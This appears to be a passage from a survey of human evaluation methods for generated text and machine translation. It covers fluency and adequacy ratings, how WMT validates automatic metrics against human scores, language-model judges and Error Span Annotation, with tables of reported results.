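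One method in the study replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms without checking which sense of the word was meant, so it turned "wage floor" into "wage story". The method had the highest fluency scores but a poor adequacy score, and an overall score would have obscured that difference.

#### Fluency first, then the graph

In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems*, Manning, Wein and Schneider (2020) evaluated sentences generated from Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom that leaves out tense, number and word order. The same graph can stand for "Georgia labeled Russia's support an act of annexation" and for a passive version of that sentence, so a reference sentence would be only one of many correct answers. Manning and colleagues recruited raters who could read the graphs, which let the researchers ask about adequacy without presenting any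 sentence as the standard.

In the first half of the survey, raters saw only the sentences and scored their fluency on a slider from 0 to 100. In the second half, they scored the same sentences for adequacy with the graph beside them. Each page showed different systems' versions of the same graph and the unmarked human original. A rater could probably work out the intended meaning from the better versions before scoring the worse ones for fluency, so the fluency scores weren't completely independent of meaning.

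Fluency and adequacy scores correlated at 0.68 in a pilot with 25 sentences and at 0.58 in the main survey, which had 100 sentences and newer systems. Manning and colleagues take this to mean that raters could largely separate fluency from adequacy. They suggest the correlation fell because the main survey had clearer instructions and fewer very bad sentences.

The second explanation fits the other evidence. As Denkowski and Lavie pointed out, garbled sentences score low on both fluency and adequacy, so a batch with many of them will produce a high correlation between the two scores however carefully people rate. Ye and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 for machine translations from the early 2000s. In RankME, whose three neural systems rarely wrote garbled sentences, the correlation was at most 0.15. A high correlation may therefore be due as much to the texts as to the raters, which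 makes it a weaker argument for merging the two questions.

In the main survey, raters also ticked boxes for three kinds of adequacy problem. The table gives the average scores and the percentage of judgments in which raters ticked each box.

| System | Fluency | Adequacy | Couldn't understand | Information missing | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas | 78.1 | 81.5 | 10.0% | 34.5% | 12.0% |
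| Zhu | 71.6 | 74.1 | 15.5% | 36.0% | 25.5% |
| Ribeiro | 67.1 | 64.4 | 19.5% | 47.0% | 31.5% |
| Guo | 62.1 | 68.5 | 22.0% | 41.0% | 21.5% |
| Manning (rule-based) | 36.9 | 54.1 | 57.5% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Human original | 87.6 | 93.7 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 10.0% |

Ribeiro's system scored higher than Guo's on fluency and lower on adequacy. Averaging the two scores gives 65.7 and 65.3, which hides these differences. Raters found added information in the output of Ribeiro's system in nearly a third of their judgments. In one sentence about a laboratory storing deadly bacteria, it wrote "prostitution" where the original had "plague".

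Manning's own system, which relied mostly on hand-written rules, omitted and added less information than any other system but had the lowest adequacy score. It often dropped small words, as in "Thank you read", and raters found more than half of its output incomprehensible. A developer who saw only the adequacy score might wrongly blame it on missing facts from the graph rather than on poor grammar.

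The tick boxes were less reliable than the sliders. Kappa was 0.37 for incomprehensible sentences, 0.44 for missing information and 0.35 for added information. Raters apparently had to guess what counted as added. At least one ticked "added" for sentences that weren't in the present tense, although AMR doesn't specify tense. Raters also ticked it for 10% of the human originals, so the 9.0% for Manning's system may contain few real additions.

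#### A later study with four points

Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025), in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, used a newer kind of graph that extends AMR to more languages. Six college students rated sentences in their native language, English or Chinese, first for fluency and then for how much of a reference's meaning each sentence kept. The fluency survey again included the reference among the sentences to rate, but didn't present it as a standard.

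| Score | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Flawless: no mistakes | All of the meaning |
| 3 | Good: few or minor mistakes, mostly understandable | Most of it, with a little missing or added |
| 2 | Poor: many or serious mistakes, hard to understand | Little of it, with much lost or much added |
| 1 | Nonsense: not understandable | None: unrelated to the reference |

The wording fixes two weaknesses of the Linguistic Data Consortium's scales. Additions now lower the adequacy score, and raters no longer have to distinguish "much" from "most". The instructions also told raters to ignore grammar and spelling when judging adequacy. However, three of the four fluency descriptions use the word "understandable", so that scale still depends partly on meaning.

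The students' scores correlated with one another at 0.72 for fluency and 0.78 for adequacy in English, and at 0.55 and 0.64 in Chinese. The human originals averaged only 3.35 out of 4 for English fluency. Many came from transcribed speech, and the instructions told raters not to mark down pauses. A system that scored 3.35 would therefore be rated as fluent as the people who supplied the data, but a reader couldn't tell this from the label "Good".

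### Fifteen meanings of "fluency"

Even this small group of studies uses its terms inconsistently. Espinosa and colleagues used "adequacy" to mean keeping the reference's meaning, while Belz and Kow used it to mean helping someone find a picture. Carroll and ARPA had already used "informativeness" for two different things, and *RankME* uses it for a third, adequacy.

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, went through the 578 papers published from 2000 to 2019 at the main conference on text generation and its European counterpart, and found 165 with a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. Howcroft and colleagues then worked out from each paper what the raters had actually judged and gave matching criteria the same name, which left 71 criteria.

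Papers that said they measured fluency used the word in 15 different senses, though the published list seems to repeat one. In some papers, fluency meant grammaticality. In others it meant readability, resemblance to human writing, or the quality of both form and content. "Readability" had ten meanings, "coherence" eight and "naturalness" six.

Because studies define fluency differently, it is unsafe to combine their results. For example, one paper might find that a system's fluency improved by half a point while another finds no change. If raters in the first paper judged only grammar and those in the second also judged content, the results don't conflict, and their average has no clear meaning. Correlations between fluency and adequacy are also unsafe to combine, because the correlation should be high when the definition of fluency includes content.

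Readers often can't check what an evaluation measured. The survey by Howcroft and colleagues, which Belz and colleagues used for their figures on missing questions and definitions, also found that 98 of the 478 evaluations didn't name the criterion. Fifty of the questions that papers reported, or that Howcroft and colleagues could reconstruct, covered two or more criteria, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Raters may weigh these criteria differently, which could make the scores vary more.

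The count of 15 is rough. When nine of the researchers independently classified a test set of papers, their agreement on which criterion a paper had measured was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They revised their guidelines once more before the final round. The disagreement still supports their argument, because it is good evidence that the papers didn't explain what they measured.

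Howcroft and colleagues asked authors to report each criterion's name and definition and the exact question put to raters. Four years later, in *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues still found widely differing names and definitions, and built an interactive tool for looking up standard ones. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) list 114 of them. With standard names, readers could identify which studies set out to measure the same thing. Whether raters measured it would still depend on the wording of the question and on what else they could see, as the quality scores in *RankME* show.

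### What recent papers report

Reporting hasn't improved much. Mei and colleagues checked each of their 284 papers for 20 details that someone repeating the evaluation would need. The median paper gave seven. Nearly all named the criteria, but only about half included the guidelines for raters. These figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague.

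Response formats also varied across the papers. Yes/no judgments appeared in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons and Likert scales in 22% each, and numeric scales in 21%. Among papers that reported the numbers of raters and items, the medians were three raters and 170 items. None of the papers used a power analysis, which estimates how many ratings are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

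Only 6% of the papers described filtering out poor ratings, and 65% didn't say where they had recruited their raters. Some were probably students or colleagues, who need less checking than strangers on a crowd platform. For crowd workers, the omission matters more than it used to, because a worker can now have a language model do the rating. The hidden checks in direct assessment might not catch this, since a language model could well pass them more easily than a tired human.

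The share of papers that include human evaluation is also falling. Mei and colleagues' counts imply that 61% of papers on longer generated texts included it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Yang and colleagues, who include papers on translation, report a fall from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. By then, 46% of papers used a language model to judge the output.

After allowing for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with a language model as judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human ratings, so the models haven't simply replaced human raters. Some researchers now collect human ratings mainly to check whether the model's judgments can be trusted. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in how those papers describe their raters or their questions, although an error in the human ratings carries over into every later result that relies on the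 judge.

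## Using human ratings to validate automatic metrics, 2007 to 2026

Researchers also use human ratings to decide which automatic metrics to trust when there is no money for another round of rating. WMT has tested metrics every year since 2007 by checking how closely their scores follow human ratings of the same translations. Because metrics are judged against these ratings, changing the question raters answer can change which metric ranks highest.

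### How one metric can both win and lose

The simplest test compares two rankings of the same systems, one from the metric and one from the raters. In 2007 Callison-Burch and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

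Suppose raters have ranked four systems for adequacy and again for fluency, and a researcher has to choose between metrics X and Y.

| System | Adequacy rank | Fluency rank | Rank from metric X | Rank from metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The squared rank differences between metric X and adequacy add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Metric Y's correlation with adequacy is 0.6. For fluency, the correlations are 0.4 for X and 0.8 for Y. The researcher would pick X based on adequacy and Y based on fluency, although neither metric's output has changed.

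Pairwise accuracy, a newer measure, is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters. It gives the same result here. X matches the raters on five of the six pairs for adequacy and four for fluency, while Y matches them on four for adequacy and five for fluency.

With enough ratings of each segment, researchers can run the same kind of test segment by segment, checking whether a metric gives the higher score to the translation that raters scored higher.

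### BLEU's results in 2007

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared metrics with all four kinds of judgment they collected that year. The table gives the average correlations for BLEU, the word-overlap metric.

| Direction | Adequacy | Fluency | Sentence ranking | Phrase ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 0.657 | 0.445 | 0.352 | 0.409 |
| Into English | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.672 | 0.602 |

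For translation out of English, BLEU had the highest correlation of six metrics with human ratings of both adequacy and fluency, but the fifth highest with human rankings of sentences. WMT soon dropped the adequacy and fluency scores, which had favored BLEU in this direction, and kept the ranking.

The fall to fifth place may be due to chance. The top metric's correlation with sentence ranking was 0.385, only 0.033 above BLEU's. Swapping two adjacent systems in an otherwise perfect ranking of six lowers ρ by 0.057, and each average covers only a handful of system rankings. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that they had few items and ran no significance tests.

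BLEU's drop from 0.657 to 0.352 is much larger. All six metrics correlated better with adequacy than with fluency or sentence ranking, but for translation into English, ten of the eleven metrics correlated better with fluency than with adequacy.

The human judgments exposed one large fault in the metrics, which underrated entries from SYSTRAN, a company known for rule-based translation. Those entries came first in 32% of the human rankings but only 2% of the metrics' rankings.

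### Outlier systems

In 2014 WMT switched to Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks. Swapping two nearly equal systems therefore has little effect on the correlation, but a single very bad system can change it a great deal, as one did in the 2016 Russian–English scores.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured how outlier systems affected the results of WMT's 2019 test of metrics, which compared metric scores with direct assessment ratings. They divided the distance between each system's human score and the median by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They then removed every system with a result above 2.5 and recalculated the correlations between metric and human scores.

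| Language pair and metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German, YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati–English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with its source, gave the worst English–German system a low score. Its scores for the other systems did not correlate with the human ratings.

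Removing outlier systems can also hide errors that a developer would want to know about. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the worst system too high, so their correlations with human ratings rose when it was removed.

Correlations over a few similar systems are hardly more informative. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1.

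Mathur and colleagues therefore also looked at decisions about pairs of systems, because researchers use metrics to compare systems. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to three points, human ratings showed no significant difference in more than half the cases. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points. When BLEU showed no significant difference, human ratings did show one in about half the cases.

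WMT has since moved to measures based on pairs. For whole systems, its 2025 test used soft pairwise accuracy, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives one p-value and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. The metric earns

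1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

averaged over all pairs. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.30, the metric earns 0.72 for that pair. It loses some credit for being less certain than the raters, but far less than it would for confidently choosing the other system.

### Changing the answer key

WMT tests quality estimation systems, which work without a reference translation, in the same way as metrics. In the 2013 test, a person corrected each translation and a program calculated the share of words that had changed, which served as the correct score. In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) collected at least 15 direct assessments of adequacy for each of the same English–Spanish translations and used them to retest the 17 systems.

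| System | Place with edit-based scores | Place with direct assessment |
|---|---|---|
| DCU-SYMC-rc | 1 | 2 |
| SHEFMIN-FS | 2 | 7 |
| DCU-SYMC-ra | 3 | 6 |
| CMU-ISL-noB | 5 | 1 |

The last four places were the same with both keys, but the winners differed, even though the keys correlated at 0.678. That correlation was fairly high compared with the 0.543 to 0.779 that Graham and colleagues found in nine language pairs.

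They recommend direct assessment as the standard for validating metrics, and give an example of how edit-based scores can go wrong. An editor left an ungrammatical Spanish sentence unchanged, so it counted as perfect, while raters gave it 43 out of 100. But a correlation between the two sets of scores cannot show which is wrong, and they also measure different things. An editor normally corrects grammar as well as meaning, while these raters judged only adequacy. A system good at predicting clumsy wording would therefore do better when judged against the edit-based scores.

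Freitag and colleagues repeated WMT's 2020 test of metrics with different raters and a different rating task, using MQM scores from their professional translators. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that metric and human scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order.

| Average correlation, Chinese–English | With WMT's ratings | With MQM |
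|---|---|---|
| Baseline metrics, such as BLEU | 0.514 | 0.343 |
| All metrics | 0.309 | 0.443 |

The simple baselines looked better than the average metric when judged against WMT's ratings, but worse when judged against MQM. WMT's crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference, as the baselines do. If both gave higher scores to translations worded like the reference, that would explain the reversal. Freitag and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with only eight systems, the average correlations for this language pair were not statistically significant with either set of ratings.

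Almost every metric Freitag and colleagues tested agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human scores did. A metric can therefore get a poor result because the human ratings it is compared with are poor. But the metrics also made serious errors of their own. For English–German, the professional raters ranked all the human translations above the machine ones, and the metrics mostly failed to do so. Adding the human translations to the comparison lowered the metrics' average correlation with MQM from 0.637 to 0.123.

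### Ratings as training data

BLEU follows a fixed formula, so researchers can use ratings only to test it. They train a learned metric on rated translations to predict the ratings. In an early example from the 2007 test, Liu and Gildea combined several metrics and set the weights to match WMT's 2006 ratings. They fitted one version to adequacy scores and the other to fluency scores, but the two performed almost identically. For translation into English, the adequacy version correlated with fluency scores at 0.657 and the fluency version at 0.653. WMT's 2006 raters gave both scores on the same screen, so the two sets of training scores may have been too similar to produce different metrics.

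Current learned metrics use far more ratings. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe training Google's metric MetricX-25, starting from the language model Gemma 3. In the first stage, they used standardised direct assessment scores from WMT campaigns between 2015 and 2023, which cover nearly 50 language pairs. In the second, they mixed equal amounts of raw direct assessment scores and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023. A label in the input indicates which kind of score the model should predict.

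The table compares three ways of training the metric by the percentage of segment-level comparisons it got right. The correct answers came from MQM ratings for the three named language pairs and from Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the other nine. In ESA, raters mark errors and then give a score from 0 to 100.

| Training scores | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese | Nine other pairs |
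|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment only | 50.4 | 68.5 | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 68.8 | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| Direct assessment, then both | 55.7 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 55.1 |

On single segments, training on MQM ratings helped most when the metric was also evaluated against MQM ratings. This pattern did not hold for whole systems. In English–Spanish, the version trained only on direct assessment scored 82.1 when evaluated against MQM, while the version trained only on MQM scored 78.6. Juraska and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences may be random.

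A metric trained on human ratings learns to predict answers to the specific question the raters were asked. WMT's direct assessments since 2017 have mostly measured adequacy, so detecting clumsy wording doesn't help a metric trained on them predict the scores unless that wording goes together with lost meaning. For MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues merged two rating questions by giving direct assessment scores the ESA label, because both protocols use a 0 to 100 scale and have similar score distributions. But similar distributions don't show that raters would give the same translation the same score under both protocols.

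Faults in the ratings can also carry over to the metric. Juraska and colleagues left out the 2021 ratings of translations into English because the ratings were poor. They kept standardised scores from the other years, although Knowles found that such scores can depend on which systems a rater saw together. Because WMT's data contain few examples of some kinds of bad translation, they also added artificial ones, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

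### Whether WMT's tests favour adequacy

MQM annotators mark errors of both meaning and language, but the total score used to judge automatic metrics can favor adequacy over fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, used the errors marked in five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024 to compute separate adequacy and fluency scores for each system. The two scores favored different systems in 26% to 33% of pairs, and in those pairs the total MQM score matched the adequacy score's preference 86% of the time.

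This is because the systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency. The variance of their scores, averaged over the test sets, was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency. If adequacy penalties range over three points and fluency penalties over half a point, adequacy will usually determine which system has the higher total, so metrics that track adequacy will do better in the test.

Shayegh and colleagues distinguish two causes. First, annotators may generally consider errors of meaning more severe and penalise them more heavily. The researchers did not try to remove this effect, because it reflects experts' views about errors. Second, the chosen systems may happen to differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To isolate this cause, the researchers divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's own segments. Doubling every adequacy penalty would leave this ratio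 unchanged. It averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the choice of systems did favour adequacy.

They then built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each segment, they sorted the translations by adequacy and gave the best to the first artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on. They did the same for fluency, and tested 13 metrics on the two sets of artificial systems together.

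| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, real systems | Pairwise accuracy, artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| MetricX, retrained on MQM only | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4th) | 0.847 (1st) |

When adequacy and fluency ranked two real systems differently, CometKiwi XXL matched the adequacy ranking 78% of the time and the retrained MetricX 58%. Their change of places therefore fits the idea that the original test favours metrics that lean towards adequacy. The result for AdequacyX does not fit this idea. Shayegh and colleagues had trained it on adequacy errors alone, yet it rose to first place in the test meant to reduce adequacy's advantage. This may be partly because total MQM still matched the adequacy ranking 74% of the time when adequacy and fluency disagreed about two artificial systems.

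The experiment also gives limited evidence of what direct assessments contribute as training data. The published MetricX-24 was trained on direct assessments and artificial examples as well as MQM, and its scores favored adequacy 64% of the time, six points more than those of the version retrained on MQM alone. But on the artificial systems the two versions were almost equal, at 70% and 69%.

#### Reweighting real systems

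In a follow-up, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, criticise the artificial systems as unrealistic. They also give up the aim of removing bias, because nobody knows how much translation systems in general differ in adequacy and fluency. Instead they let the researcher choose the balance, which they define as

β = adequacy variance / (adequacy variance + fluency variance)

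The average variances above give 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. To lower β, a program gives more weight to systems that differ in fluency and less to the others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible.

Even slightly reweighting adequacy and fluency changed the order of the MetricX and xCOMET metrics for Chinese–English in 2023, but the order stayed largely the same for English–German in 2024. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two test sets to illustrate both outcomes, so we can't infer from them how common each is. The method also can't make up for missing data. Hardly any systems in the Japanese–Chinese data differed mainly in fluency, so a test of how well metrics detect fluency would rely on very few systems. With β fixed, metric rankings still depended on which systems were included, so the balance between adequacy and fluency is only part of the problem.

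### Language models as judges

A large language model can follow written instructions to evaluate translations, without training on ratings. In WMT's 2025 test, models used this way were the best at ranking whole systems. Three older metrics that compare the translation with a reference translation (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) did better on single segments, which surprised Lavie and colleagues.

Two studies from October 2026 compare judges with people in more detail by checking whether they mark the same errors. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of each annotator's marks that the other also made. An F1 of 1 means complete agreement.

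In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) gave four models the MQM instructions for English–German and Chinese–English texts that people had annotated three times.

| What both annotators had to find | F1, two people | F1, model and person |
|---|---|---|
| An error in overlapping text | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| A major error | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
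| A minor error | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| A mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| A grammar error | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| No errors in the segment | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The 0.51 is generous, because two marks counted as matching if they shared even one character. People agreed much less about grammar and awkward style than about mistranslation, partly because mistranslation was the most common error type and rarer errors are harder to match. Still, anyone who validates a judge's fluency score against marked errors is relying on the less reliable marks.

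The models had the most trouble with minor errors, which matter more as translations improve. But one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on overall MQM scores for Chinese–English about as well as people agreed with each other. None of the four was among the strongest models available by October 2026, so the gaps are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) used newer models and put more work into the instructions. Three professional linguists annotated 600 English–Russian translations. Two of them supplied the answer key, and the third competed against the models.

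| Evaluator | F1 for marked errors | Better of two translations chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 0.455 | 75.3% |
| Assessors without translation training | 0.428 | 68.0% |
| WMT's annotators | 0.206 | 42.7% |
| ORBIT, one model | 0.487 | 67.0% |
| ORBIT, three models combined | 0.521 | 69.3% |

ORBIT, the judge that Popov and colleagues built, matched two experts' marks more closely than a third expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost. The third expert was still better at choosing between translations by MQM score. When the experts judged accuracy and fluency separately, the combined version of ORBIT reached the experts' level on both. The F1 figures from the two studies aren't comparable because the studies used different languages, error schemes and matching rules.

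"Language model judge", like "direct assessment", is a loose label. The same model's F1 ranged from 0.270 to 0.393 depending on its instructions. Adding examples annotated by WMT's raters lowered F1 from 0.393 to 0.370, while adding examples that several experts had agreed on raised it. WMT's annotators had found only 12.3% of the errors in the experts' answer key. If their annotations had been the answer key, a judge would have scored lower for finding the errors they missed.

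### Agreement with raters and use to readers

In 2026 WMT added a more practical test, which asks automatic systems to identify error-free segments that someone could publish or use without further human work (WMT, 2026). The answer key again comes from human annotations, and the segments are several sentences long. In the WMT data that Almaghout and colleagues used, also mostly long texts, agreement between two people on which segments were error-free had an F1 of only 0.10.

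Even reliable human ratings would not show whether a text misleads its readers. The museum visitors mostly missed the misleading errors, so a metric that exactly reproduced their ratings would correlate perfectly with them and miss the same errors.

Researchers could validate metrics against what readers can do with a translation. Freitag and colleagues mention measuring this with reading comprehension questions or with a gap-filling task, in which readers restore words missing from a reference with only the machine translation to help them. The choice of human measure could also matter here, since the Japanese system with the best comprehension score in ARPA's 1994 evaluation had the worst adequacy and fluency scores.

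For WMT's 2025 evaluation, several research groups wrote examples designed to expose weaknesses in metrics. Lavie and colleagues report that fluent text unrelated to the source could still score too high on current metrics, and a reader who doesn't know the source language would have trouble spotting the mismatch too.

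## Marking errors before giving one score, 2024 to 2026

By 2023 WMT was using direct assessment with a labelled slider for most of its main results and MQM for testing automatic metrics. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment, and many languages have few or no trained annotators. They proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. Raters mark errors, as in MQM, but then give the segment one score from 0 to 100, as in direct assessment.

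### From marked errors to a score

An ESA rater works through a whole document, with each source segment above its translation. They highlight each error and label it minor or major. An error is minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable. Raters don't sort errors into categories such as accuracy and fluency. To mark an omission, they highlight the word "missing", which the software adds to the end of every translation. After marking the errors, they set the slider.

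Raters first complete a tutorial with the correct answers supplied. Most of its items translate a German sentence that means "The dog ran outside".

| Translation | What the rater should mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside | Nothing | 100 |
| The dog walked outside | "walked", as minor | 80 |
| The dog stayed inside | "stayed inside", as major | 20 |
| The walked outside | "missing", as major | 5 |
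| A correct but unnatural translation of another sentence | Nothing | About 70 |

The last item loses 30 points for poor style alone, more than "walked" loses for a small change of meaning. An ESA score therefore isn't an adequacy score, and it can reflect faults that the rater hasn't marked.

Kocmi and colleagues could have calculated the score from the marked errors, as in MQM, but saw two problems. MQM penalties grow with the length of the text. A segment with two major errors loses 10 points, and if the text and its translation were both duplicated, it would lose 20, although the quality hadn't changed. One mistake can also produce several marks. In their data, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data. That verb form has two parts, so the rater marked the same mistake twice.

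The raters' scores still depended on the errors they marked, mostly the major ones. The score had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors and −0.20 with the number of minor ones. Weighting a major error 4.8 times as heavily as a minor one best reproduced the scores, which gives some independent support to the 5-to-1 ratio that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for MQM.

### Comparison with MQM and direct assessment

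Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English–German translations of the same texts from WMT 2023, 12 by machines and one by a person. Eight bilingual annotators rated the translations with ESA, and ten translators from another company repeated the ratings. Ten annotators experienced in MQM also marked the translations using that method. WMT had already collected MQM annotations and direct assessments of these translations, and Kocmi and colleagues used WMT's MQM scores as the standard.

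| Scores compared with WMT's MQM | System pairs in the same order | Correlation on single segments |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | 94.9% | 0.227 and 0.250 (two groups) |
| ESA, calculated from the marked errors | 89.7% | 0.170 and 0.236 (two groups) |
| MQM, repeated | 94.9% | 0.189 |
| WMT's direct assessment | 88.5% | 0.209 |

The 13 translations form 78 pairs, so ESA ordered 74 pairs the same way as WMT's MQM, and direct assessment ordered 69 that way. The comparison should favour the repeated MQM because the standard is also MQM, but ESA did as well. The comparison is weaker evidence against direct assessment. On single segments, direct assessment came between ESA and the repeated MQM, and all the correlations were low.

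The human translation ranked clearly ahead of every system under WMT's MQM, but in the second group under direct assessment. Kocmi and colleagues treat this as a weakness of direct assessment because they assume that the human translation was best. They suggest that direct assessment is more sensitive to fluency and style, which account for 60% of the errors that WMT's MQM annotators marked in the human translation. They cite Martindale and Carpuat in support, whose pilot survey measured readers' trust in translations rather than direct assessment scores.

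ESA raters were more consistent than MQM annotators. When the same people rated the same documents again two months later, their two sets of segment scores correlated at 0.403 under ESA and 0.189 under MQM. Scores from different groups correlated at 0.482 under ESA and 0.281 under MQM, but this comparison is less fair. Both ESA groups used the same software, while the two MQM groups used different software, saw the documents in a different order and worked to very different standards. WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, and the new group marked 0.53.

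The two ESA groups also marked different numbers of errors, 0.45 and 1.00 per segment. Yet the group that marked more errors gave slightly higher scores, averaging 84.5 compared with 81.8. Error counts from different groups are hard to compare even when their scores are similar.

Kocmi and colleagues did not repeat the direct assessments, so they have no agreement or timing figures for that method. They call direct assessment less reliable than ESA, but only the system rankings in their experiment support this. They also measured how well a small sample of each method's scores reproduced the ranking from all of its scores. Direct assessment averaged 94.5% and ESA 93.9%. These figures don't suggest that direct assessment was noisier, but they don't show that it was better either, because different raters produced the two sets of scores.

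The typical annotator spent 34 seconds on a segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. MQM annotators earned twice as much per hour, so labour cost about a third as much per segment with ESA.

The marked errors are a less complete record of a translation's faults than the scores. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters marked the random words in 56% of cases, compared with 76% for MQM annotators. But the ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86% of cases. Many raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it.

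### ESA at WMT in 2024 and 2025

WMT introduced ESA in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025, professional annotators rated 60 systems, using MQM for two of the human-evaluated language pairs and ESA for the rest (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

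Scores from these campaigns are hard to compare between languages. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) took the translation that WMT's 2025 raters had scored highest for each paragraph. Those translations averaged 98.9 for English–Chinese and 83.4 for English–Icelandic. The gap may come from differences in translation quality or in how strict the raters were.

Annotators agreed moderately on where the errors were. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), linguists re-rated WMT 2024 translations. Three annotators also applied ESA to the same texts, and 59% of their marks overlapped. Averaging their scores gave steadier results than using one annotator and changed the order of the systems slightly. In the 2025 data, Almaghout and colleagues found that raters agreed poorly about missing text. Raters can't highlight missing text in the translation, and they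 notice it only if they check the source.

### Several translations on one screen

A rater who sees one translation at a time must reread the source for every system and may overlook an error that another translation would have made obvious. WMT's rankings before 2017 avoided this by showing up to five translations together, but they recorded only an order. Song, Riley and colleagues returned to the idea in 2025 with a version of MQM in which annotators mark errors in two translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) say that this method produces better annotations but doubt that it can be extended beyond two documents.

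Contrastive ESA (cESA) shows several translations of a document in columns beside the source. Raters mark minor and major errors in each translation and score each of its segments from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They can return to earlier screens and change their answers. Because the scores are absolute, researchers can average them for each system without a program like TrueSkill to combine comparisons.

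Zouhar and colleagues tested cESA on English–Japanese texts from WMT 2025, with 97 segments in 38 documents. The sources were news articles, videos and screenshots of social media, and the raters were professional translators. A small trial used four translations of each document and compared the old ESA interface with the new one, showing one translation at a time in both. A larger trial used ten translations, nine by machines and one by a person, and varied how many appeared together. Both trials included duplicate translations to check how consistently each rater scored the same translation.

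| Trial and method | Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between raters, in points | Gap for the same rater, in points | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ESA | 1 | 151.0 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Small, cESA | 1 | 167.3 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Large, cESA | 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Large, cESA | 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| Large, cESA | 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
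| Large, cESA | 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

#### New instructions alone

In the small trial, the gap between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and the 99% confidence intervals for the two figures don't overlap. But raters spent 16 seconds longer on each segment and marked more errors. Zouhar and colleagues changed the instructions, the tutorial, the labels and the slider together, so it isn't possible to tell from the trial which change helped.

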